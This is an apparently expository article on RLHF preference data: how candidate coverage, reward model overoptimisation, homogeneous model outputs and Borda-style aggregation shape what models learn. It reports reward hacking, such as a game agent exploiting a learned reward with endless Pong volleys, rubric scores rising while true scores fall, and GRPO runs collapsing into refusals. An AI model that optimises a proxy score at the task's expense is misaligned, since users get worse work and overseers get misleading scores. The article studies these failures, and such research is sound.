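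Counting whole responses may also be too strict. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the features that vary in the target model's output also vary in the sampled responses. Their measure is never larger than the maximum ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it can be much smaller. By this standard, ratings could cover a religious condolence that nobody has seen if replies to other prompts contain enough religious language and people value it the same way in those replies as in condolences. The second condition may fail, since someone who enjoys a psalm in a wedding speech might not want one after a death.

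Poor coverage also makes ratings less informative. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, no method limited to n comparisons from the reference policy can reduce error faster than C/n, where C is their measure of how poor the coverage is. If C is 100 times as large, the same accuracy can require 100 times as many comparisons. New ratings of the updated model's responses can reduce error faster.

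### When training leaves the rated responses behind

An early demonstration of the problem came from video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues trained programs on comparisons between one- to two-second clips of their behaviour. They normally gathered comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they gathered them all at the start and then let the program maximise the scores it had learned to predict.

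This variant did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The researchers used the game's true score to decide which clip was better, so human error cannot explain the failure. They concluded that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the program's behaviour changed after the comparisons ended. Early clips presumably showed an unskilled player losing many points and winning few.

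Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of failure, called reward model overoptimisation, in language models. Asking people to judge the output at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised language models against those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell.

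One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true score followed

gain = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constant a reflects the initial benefit of optimisation, and b reflects the damage that builds up later. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d replacing the second d in the formula.

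Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data, for which the reward model is less reliable. They suspect this because random errors in the scores would not be enough to cause a decline. Picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so the true gain is smaller than predicted. But if the errors are independent of true quality and both follow a bell curve, the true score still rises with the predicted one.

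The size of a reward model's errors matters less than whether they favour the wrong responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount and still ranks them perfectly. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality does not always rise and then fall, but can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

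In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models improved with more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both reached their peak true score at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the true score a model achieved at a given divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

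### Measurements from 2026

Newer forms of reward still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods also deteriorate at high KL divergence, even though they have no separate reward model. It also reports that reward models do better on validation tests when they write out their reasoning before judging than when they give only an answer. This advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a language model against these reward models. Good results on familiar kinds of response are therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model will judge the responses that training eventually produces.

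*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern with rubrics, which are written criteria for judging an answer. In one experiment, a model trained on medical questions was tested on a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. Its true score, as the study measured it, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and had fallen by step 600, while its score from the training rubric climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

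Aouad and colleagues measured how much further a developer can safely optimise with more comparisons. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them. A reward model with 70 billion parameters then picked the better response in up to 300,000 pairs. They trained much smaller reward models on these choices and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Nobody had compared responses to the new prompts, so every score relied on generalisation, but the chosen responses were still better than average.

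The improvement at the peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

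According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, if every rated response were relevant to every prompt, raising the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the upper limit on improvement from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing more risks overoptimisation. They have yet to test this with human raters or by training a language model. Their candidate responses also came from a single model, so the experiment is much better evidence of how well ratings generalise to that model's usual output than to responses it hardly ever writes.

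Overoptimisation curves also reveal only one kind of mistake, which is scoring an unrated response too high. Training then makes that response common, and the true score may drop. A response scored too low stays rare, so the curve doesn't show the mistake. In the worked example, the model writes the religious condolence once in 27,000 replies because the reward model scores it −5. The model's secular condolences still improve, so the curve goes up even if many of the people reading them would have preferred a prayer.

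## How much of what people want is missing from model outputs?

To find out what ratings of a model's own responses leave out, researchers have to show people other responses and see whether they choose them. Zhang and colleagues did this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, then checked whether 21 language models tend to write the kinds of response that people chose. Their study, revised in February 2026, is probably the most direct evidence on the question, though its main figure is easy to misread.

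### What people chose when they had more options

To find out which differences between responses matter to people, the researchers first asked about 200 people in each country to judge prepared responses to ten prompts. Anyone who liked none of them could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. Two differences in values stood out. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified both in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

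One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while those with secular-rational values put more weight on reason, individual autonomy and social change. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values emphasize economic and physical security and tend to have low trust and tolerance. Those with self-expression values prioritize things like environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

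For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The prompts were everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?"

One of the four responses was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. The same model generated the other three when the researchers prompted it for different perspectives on a dimension of values. On the religious dimension, for example, people could choose a traditional response, a secular-rational one or a balanced one. In 70% of the sets, the responses varied along Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, and in the rest they varied on gender roles or individualism.

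Zhang and colleagues scored each choice of a secular-rational or self-expression response as 1, a balanced response as 0.5, and a traditional or survival response as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most averages were near the middle, but every country had many people who leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. The spread looked similar in all five countries, perhaps because requests for productivity tips don't involve the questions about God or abortion that the original dimensions were based on.

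However, an individual's average is based on very few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts would have concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if they were evenly split. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, leaving about three choices per dimension for a typical American. Someone who picked at random three times among the other responses would average exactly 0.5 only 26% of the time, so chance probably explains part of the spread.

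### What the 41% figure measures

The researchers next gave the same prompts to 21 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response from the survey and judge which was more secular-rational, or which showed more self-expression values. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels on the survey responses 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost every model leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values.

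Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, they found the lowest score any model received on each of two dimensions, then counted the people whose own scores were at least that high on both. The 41% may be more than any single model matches, because the two lowest scores may belong to different models.

In another respect, the measure can overstate the gap between people and models. Suppose a person always picks the balanced response, and a model's answers are always very slightly more secular than that response. The person scores 0.5 and the model scores 1, even though she might be happy with what the model writes. The figure shows that the models lean one way and many people do not, but it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike the models' answers.

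The popularity of the default response supports the same conclusion. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected from random picking. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so many sets had two responses at that end of the scale. Including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and scores on the traditional to secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

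These percentages also give a simpler estimate of what is missing. The share of choices that went to responses Llama wrote only because the researchers had asked for other perspectives ranged from 39% in the United States to 65% in India. Some of those responses may have differed little from the default, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because a language model wrote all four options and people may have wanted something that none of them offered. The researchers add that people were judging answers to someone else's prompts and may have been thinking about qualities other than values.

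The gap also depends on language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B praised Wikipedia's inclusivity and value for civic engagement. In Hindi, it stressed that Wikipedia is free and neutral and saves time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might get more varied candidate responses by generating them in one language and translating them into another, but they did not test this.

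### Asking for four responses at once

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a set of four candidate responses included each kind of value. They found that 60–80% of sets sampled in the ordinary way had no traditional response or no survival response. Their averages across models were a little worse than that range for traditional values, with only 15% of sets including a traditional response and 30% including a survival one. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random word choices don't necessarily produce different values.

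As an alternative, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the candidates are generated together so that one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They do this by giving one model a single instruction that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction doesn't name any of the values the researchers then measured.

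For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four ordinary samples all begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. When it wrote four responses together, one suggested starting the task for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater who picks between these two reveals something about her attitude to work, which she could hardly do by picking among the ordinary four.

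With this instruction, the share of sets that included a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. If every prompt were alike, 15% coverage from four independent draws would mean that each draw had about a 4% chance of being traditional. Reaching 60% by sampling more, without the instruction, would then take roughly 23 draws. Real prompts differ, and the number would be far higher for those where the model almost never writes a traditional response.

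The large gain from a short instruction suggests that models can write these responses but seldom do so unless asked. Even so, 40% of the new sets had no traditional response. The method is limited to the differences a model produces when asked for diverse values.

### Whether different candidates change what a model learns

The researchers then tested whether wider candidate sets let a model learn preferences it would otherwise miss. They used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people chose among model responses, often in conversations about values. They trained on 5,463 prompts and tested on another 608.

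The three versions of the dataset differed only in their candidate responses. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses independently. The second used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four responses together under the diversity instruction. In every version, a GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who cared only about one chosen value by picking the response that best fitted it.

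Zhang and colleagues used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. Prompt steering showed the model ten examples of preferred responses, while supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate preferred responses. The other two methods trained the fine-tuned models further, using either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the judge found no shift towards the chosen value.

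This table averages their published win rates over the two models and the three methods that involve training.

| Value to be learned | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

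Negatively correlated samples from one model did much better than independent samples from 21 models. The negatively correlated samples helped even with self-expression, which models already favour, because a rater can't show that she prefers a value if every response she sees expresses it.

The researchers say the fine-tuned models improved from near chance to around 70–90%. That fits most of the results, but the six trained models reached only 55–70% on secular-rational values. Independent samples were sometimes useful, and with DPO the smaller model reached 68% on self-expression. Prompt steering towards survival values also failed with the new candidates, and the smaller model won only 43% of its comparisons.

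The published margins of error for the results near 50% are so small that most comparisons with models trained on independent samples must have been ties, assuming each tie counts as half a win. Training on those samples apparently changed the values in the models' answers very little.

Using the same judge to choose the training responses and score the results limits what the experiment can prove. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values and 78% of the time about survival and self-expression values. A trained model might have learned to score well with the judge in ways that a person with those values would not recognise. Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge's errors do not affect their main point, because if a method can't learn the preferences of a perfectly consistent judge from ordinary candidates, the candidates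 are a likely cause. This is a good defence of the negative result but a weaker one of the 70–90% win rates, since no person compared the adapted models' answers.

The GRPO results need more caution because the researchers changed the weight of the KL penalty, λ, from run to run. Models trained with the independent samples tended to collapse into refusals or, in some runs, to answer "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often gave them a larger λ, which keeps a model closer to its starting point. For the smaller model and survival values, for instance, they used λ = 0.4 for both independent datasets and 0.1 for the negatively correlated one. Some of the difference in win rates may therefore come from λ. But for the smaller model and traditional values, λ was 0.1 for both one-model datasets, and the win rate still rose from 51% to 83%.

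The same method produced a public dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. The first set of responses in each conversation has three written together and one default response, and later sets have four written together. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company or other people would want. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much individuals disagree about the same responses.

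The dataset also has gaps. Llama generated all the candidate responses. Every rater needed some English, so in most of the countries the raters are unusually well educated. The researchers left politics and physical and mental health out of the prompts they prepared, though raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts. People's values might differ most on subjects like these.

### How alike are the outputs of different models?

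Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models often do not differ in the ways people care about, which limits how much pooling their responses can help. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

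Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a social media page about success. People's tastes were less uniform. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many response pairs, the raters often disagreed about which response was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well on the responses that divided people.

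High similarity between two answers to the same question is hard to interpret without knowing how similar they would be even if their ideas differed. Unrelated responses in the study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is a reference point for the scale and not a fair baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a better baseline by comparing responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, which still shows some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated responses suggested.

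The reanalysis also included a new collection of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to things such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Models can therefore produce the glacier metaphor, but someone who would like it would rarely see it in a set of four responses.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how varied people's own answers to these prompts would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may be repeating a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that rewording a prompt, for instance to ask for an unexpected metaphor, made responses more varied by several embedding-based measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.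 They still sampled each response independently, so their experiment does not test asking for several different responses at once.

Embeddings can also miss differences that readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, from overall meaning to the use of headings. For each measure they calculated

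N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between two responses by one model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between responses by different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses picked at random from the whole collection. When N is 1, two models' answers are as alike as two answers from a single model. When it is 0, they are no more alike than random pairs.

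For overall meaning, measured with embeddings, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which gives an N of 0.91. N was 0.34 for shared wording and 0.10 for how a response ends. So different models tend to make similar points in different words and formats.

When a developer builds a candidate set from several models, the responses may look varied because one has headings and another ends with an offer of further help, yet all of them may give much the same advice. Raters do care about form. In a test with eight people and 90 pairs of responses, Qiu and colleagues found that similar form made responses seem more alike, even after they accounted for similar meaning. The developer might therefore learn a lot about formatting and little about values from a rater's choice.

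Between 2024 and 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Sampling one model several times seems to give raters less choice than it used to, and mixing models somewhat more, at least in wording and style. None of these similarity studies measured whether people wanted different responses, and if nearly everyone likes the common answer, similar outputs leave out little that people want.

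### Do 21 categories cover what people want?

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, studied 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena and concluded that 21 preference categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. The most common were clarity, which appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). This finding seems to suggest that existing ratings already capture nearly everything people want.

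GPT-4o inferred these reasons, which the voters did not state themselves. The researchers showed it both responses and the voter's choice, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. It produced 4,469 different preferences, which the researchers grouped into 230 categories, keeping only the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of votes. This cutoff would have removed a preference that matters a great deal to one voter in 200, and asking for stylistic reasons would tend to miss religious or political ones.

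The 90% figure comes from a later test in which 50 people saw the responses and the original vote and had to explain the voter's choice. They could select several of five suggested reasons, or "other reason(s)", which they picked 8.35% of the time. People could therefore usually find a plausible explanation on the list for a stranger's vote, but the test doesn't show that the explanation was right, or that the 21 categories would cover what the voter most wanted from the chatbot.

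Language models also wrote both responses in every pair. The categories can therefore only describe differences between two model outputs, and they leave out any wish that neither output met. Vodrahalli and colleagues show that the categories do usefully describe the choices people made. For example, when they trained models on votes that GPT-4o had attributed to conciseness, responses became 60% shorter.

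## Does a response's learned score depend on what it was compared with?

A reward model trained on comparisons adjusts for the quality of the responses each one was compared with, just as a chess rating adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents. Both rely on the Bradley–Terry model. The adjustment works when raters agree, apart from random noise, about how good each response is. When they truly disagree, a response's score can depend on which other responses it was compared with.

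### When the opponents make no difference

When all raters share one set of Bradley–Terry scores, a reward model can match every pair's win rate at once. The same scores therefore fit best even if the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of one pair as of another. In this case, the sampling distribution μ affects only how precisely the data determine the scores.

For this to hold, the comparisons must link all the responses in a chain, and there must be enough of them for the noise to average out. The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent the right scores. A developer can work on all three conditions but cannot make raters agree. InstructGPT's contractors may have disagreed because of noise around shared scores or because their opinions really differed, but standard training treats all their disagreements as noise.

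Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is an obvious example, but the question the rater was answering can also be hidden context. In one public Anthropic dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A single score per response has to average over such differences somehow.

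### What the reward model learns when raters disagree

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model predicts too few wins for y, raising y's score reduces the training penalty. If it predicts too many, lowering the score does. Training settles where neither change helps, which for every response y means

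Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z), summing over every possible opponent z

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the share of comparisons y wins against the mix of responses it is compared with, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The left-hand side is the share of wins the reward model predicts for y against the same mix. So the model matches each response's overall win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

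The left-hand side is also the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, since all of them face the same mix of opponents. One response therefore has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the short proof above for any μ and trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to each response.

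The result connects reward models to the Borda count, a voting rule under which a candidate's chances depend on who else is running.

### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the developer shows only red and blue, blue wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

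Now green is added, and people see every pair equally often. Everybody prefers red to green, and red still beats blue 40% of the time, so red wins seven of every ten comparisons it appears in. Blue beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it wins six of ten, and green wins two. Red now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

No set of scores could fit these choices exactly. Blue beats red 60% of the time and red always beats green, so blue should nearly always beat green too, but it does so only 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores put red 0.305 points above blue and 1.546 above green. They predict that red beats blue 58% of the time (actual rate 40%), red beats green 82% of the time (actual rate 100%), and blue beats green 78% of the time (actual rate 60%). Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel when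 each colour's win rates are added together.

Whether red or blue ranks higher depends on how often green appears. If green makes up a share g of candidates and red and blue split the rest equally, red's Borda score is 0.45 + 0.55g and blue's is 0.55 + 0.05g. Red scores higher than blue only when g is more than one fifth.

| Green's share of candidates | Red's Borda score | Blue's Borda score |
|---|---|---|
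| 0% | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 10% | 0.505 | 0.555 |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 33% | 0.633 | 0.567 |

Tuning then magnifies a small lead in score. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that outputs red and blue equally often, a lead of 0.305 points for red makes the trained model about 21 times as likely to output red as blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that real training behaves this way. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five people and used this data to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name a favourite colour. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always said blue when the data included two colours and red when it included three. In another test, three simulated people had circular preferences, so that each colour beat one rival and lost to the other by two votes to one. The trained model chose green every time, though nothing in the data favoured it.

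The simulated people never made mistakes, and the model had only three one-word answers to choose from. The experiment therefore confirms that the theory can hold for a real language model, but not that such reversals are common. Some evidence suggests they may be rare in pooled data. When Xing fitted a single score per chatbot to votes from Chatbot Arena, the scores left only slightly more variation unexplained than chance alone would produce.

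People could also disagree about whether red is the wrong answer. Two of the five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, so it tends to pick a compromise over a response that a narrow majority prefers. Critics reply that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Either view could justify a choice between red and blue, but neither is a reason for that choice to depend on how often a model happened to suggest green.

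Some developers avoid this reversal, perhaps without intending to, by having several people judge each pair and keeping only the majority's verdict. In the example, the data would then show blue always beating both red and green, and red always beating green. Blue would rank first whatever green's share. However, a three-to-two majority would be recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. This approach also needs several raters per pair, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one.

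Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would win only four of every ten comparisons, and blue would lead again with six.

### Near-duplicate responses

In voting theory, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. The Borda rule does not satisfy it, since adding green reversed the group's ranking of red and blue.

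A related condition, with the same name, requires the ratio between the chances of choosing two options from a set to stay the same whatever else the set contains. The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger sets assume this, and *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is a poor assumption for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and half of them prefer dogs and half cats. Offered "dog" or "cat", they split evenly. If "feline" is added, the model keeps "dog" and "cat" level and gives "feline" the same score as "cat", so it predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would divide their half between the other two words.

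What a response is compared with matters when raters pick the best of four, as they did in some of the earliest work on language models. Xu and colleagues used the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. Each set contained one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of raters preferred the GPT-4 style, the reward model gave GPT-3.5's responses higher scores.

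For example, if 70% of raters want the informative style and don't mind which GPT-4 response they get, each GPT-4 response wins about 23% of the time and the brief GPT-3.5 response wins 30%. The reward model therefore scores the brief response 0.25 points higher. More than three quarters of raters would have to want informative answers for the reward model to correctly score those answers above the brief one.

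Splitting each choice into pairs, with the winner beating each of the other three responses, doesn't solve the problem. The brief GPT-3.5 answer rarely wins, but each win counts as three victories over GPT-4, while each GPT-4 win counts as only one over GPT-3.5. The brief answer would therefore win 56% of the comparisons between the two styles. Asking raters to rank all four responses does solve the problem, because someone who likes informative answers would then place all three GPT-4 responses above the brief one. The brief answer's share falls to the correct 30%.

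Xu and colleagues say that with ordinary pairs the flaw is not pronounced in standard RLHF, though they found serious failures in two less common training methods. Near-duplicates can still distort scores by changing the mix of responses that each one is compared with. Suppose red and blue each make up 45% of candidates and green 10%, and blue scores higher than red as a result. The model then starts suggesting "emerald" and "lime" as often as "green", and people regard all three as the same colour. Together they now make up 25% of candidates, and red overtakes blue.

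Halpern and colleagues argue that language models make this situation likely, because their responses cluster around a few substantive answers that vary in wording, order or length. For example, so many of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compare time to a river that the score of any other metaphor would depend mostly on how it compares with the river metaphors.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a standard proposed by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, based on a measure of how similar two responses are. Under this standard, if someone adds a response nearly identical to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of unrelated responses should barely change.

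A simple step towards this standard is to give each of the three greens a third of the weight, which would put blue back in front. But somebody has to decide which responses count as the same. Most similarity measures rate two condolences that differ by a line of scripture as almost identical, though that line might be all a believer cares about. The weighting also doesn't settle how often the first green should have appeared.

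### How much value can a method lose?

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three people who prefer blue value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red is then worth 0.94 on average and blue 0.6. If the three value red at only 0.1, its average falls to 0.46 and blue is the better choice. People who never make mistakes would give identical answers in both cases, because their comparisons show the order of their preferences but not the strength.

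Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the strength of people's preferences matters a great deal. A chatbot advises students on college applications, and its developer asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, an American form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

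To measure such losses, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, borrow the concept of distortion from voting theory. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and vary freely between people. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities, and everyone has the same choice sharpness, β.

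Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with an unlimited number of people. When β is 1, this is 1.08. If people would pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. When β is 10, it is 5.

So more reliable raters make the worst case worse. When β is small, a person's chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to how much more she values it, so a stronger preference produces a higher win rate. When β is large, someone who slightly prefers a response picks it almost as reliably as someone who strongly prefers it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which people always choose the response they rank higher, so their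 choices carry no information about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof relies on two groups whose votes cancel out. Suppose 18.7% of mourners value a prayer at 1 and secular condolences at 0. The other 81.3% value the prayer at 0 and every secular condolence at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the smaller group picks the prayer 99% of the time and the larger group picks it 39% of the time, so the prayer wins half of its comparisons overall. Two secular condolences also split the vote evenly.

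In every comparison in the data, the two responses are therefore equally likely to win. The prayer is worth 0.187 on average and a secular condolence 0.081, but nothing in the data shows which response is the prayer. If there are many secular condolences, a method that has to guess will almost always pick one of them, and people will get less than half the value the prayer would have given them. Weakening the larger group's preference further, and shrinking the smaller group to match, raises the ratio of the two averages to its limit of 2.34.

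A reward model that gave every response the same score would fit this data perfectly. So a good fit to people's choices doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect what responses are worth to them. Brodkey and colleagues show that the same limit applies even when the developer chooses each pair based on all earlier answers.

Other kinds of data could help. If the same person compared the same two responses many times, with independent noise each time, how often she chose each one would show how strong her preference was. With two or more comparisons per person, a method might detect that the same people keep choosing the prayer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for any method that hardly ever picks a response that loses a majority vote to every other response. Standard RLHF and the alternative described below are both methods of this kind. Training files usually don't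 record who made each choice anyway.

A developer could also ask people to report their utilities as numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the developer fits scores to these reports by least squares, the scores converge on the average utility. This requires one person's 0.9 to mean the same as another's, which is hard to check. Some companies have collected ratings of how strongly people prefer one response to another. These could perhaps supply part of the missing information, though developers sometimes discard them before training.

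### How standard training does worse than it must

Standard RLHF does not reach the limit of 2.34. Gölz and colleagues first study it without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda score. They then cap the model's KL divergence from that policy. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. Putting β = 4.6 into their formulas gives the following worst cases.

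| Method | Free to leave the reference policy | Must stay near it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard RLHF or DPO | Between 3.1 and 5.5 | No bound given; grows at least exponentially with β |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses people rate and those the model can write. The proof uses three kinds of response, which could be recipes for curry, soup and liver. Suppose 96% of people value curry at 1, soup at 0.22 and liver at 0, while the remaining 4% value liver at 1 and the other two at 0. On average, curry is worth 0.96, soup 0.21 and liver 0.04. In a direct comparison, 70% of people would choose soup over liver if β = 4.6.

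But suppose 99% of the candidates are curries. Soup and liver are then rarely compared with each other, so their scores depend on how often people choose them over curry. Liver wins 4.9% of its comparisons with curry, nearly all from the few people who love liver. Soup wins 4.6%, because most people like curry much better. Liver therefore gets a higher score than soup.

This would do no harm if the trained model could learn to suggest curry, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference policy almost never suggests curry and divides its answers between soup and liver, and the limit on KL divergence is too tight for curry to become common. Training then shifts nearly all the probability to liver. People get an average utility of about 0.04 when they could have had 0.21, a distortion of about 5.

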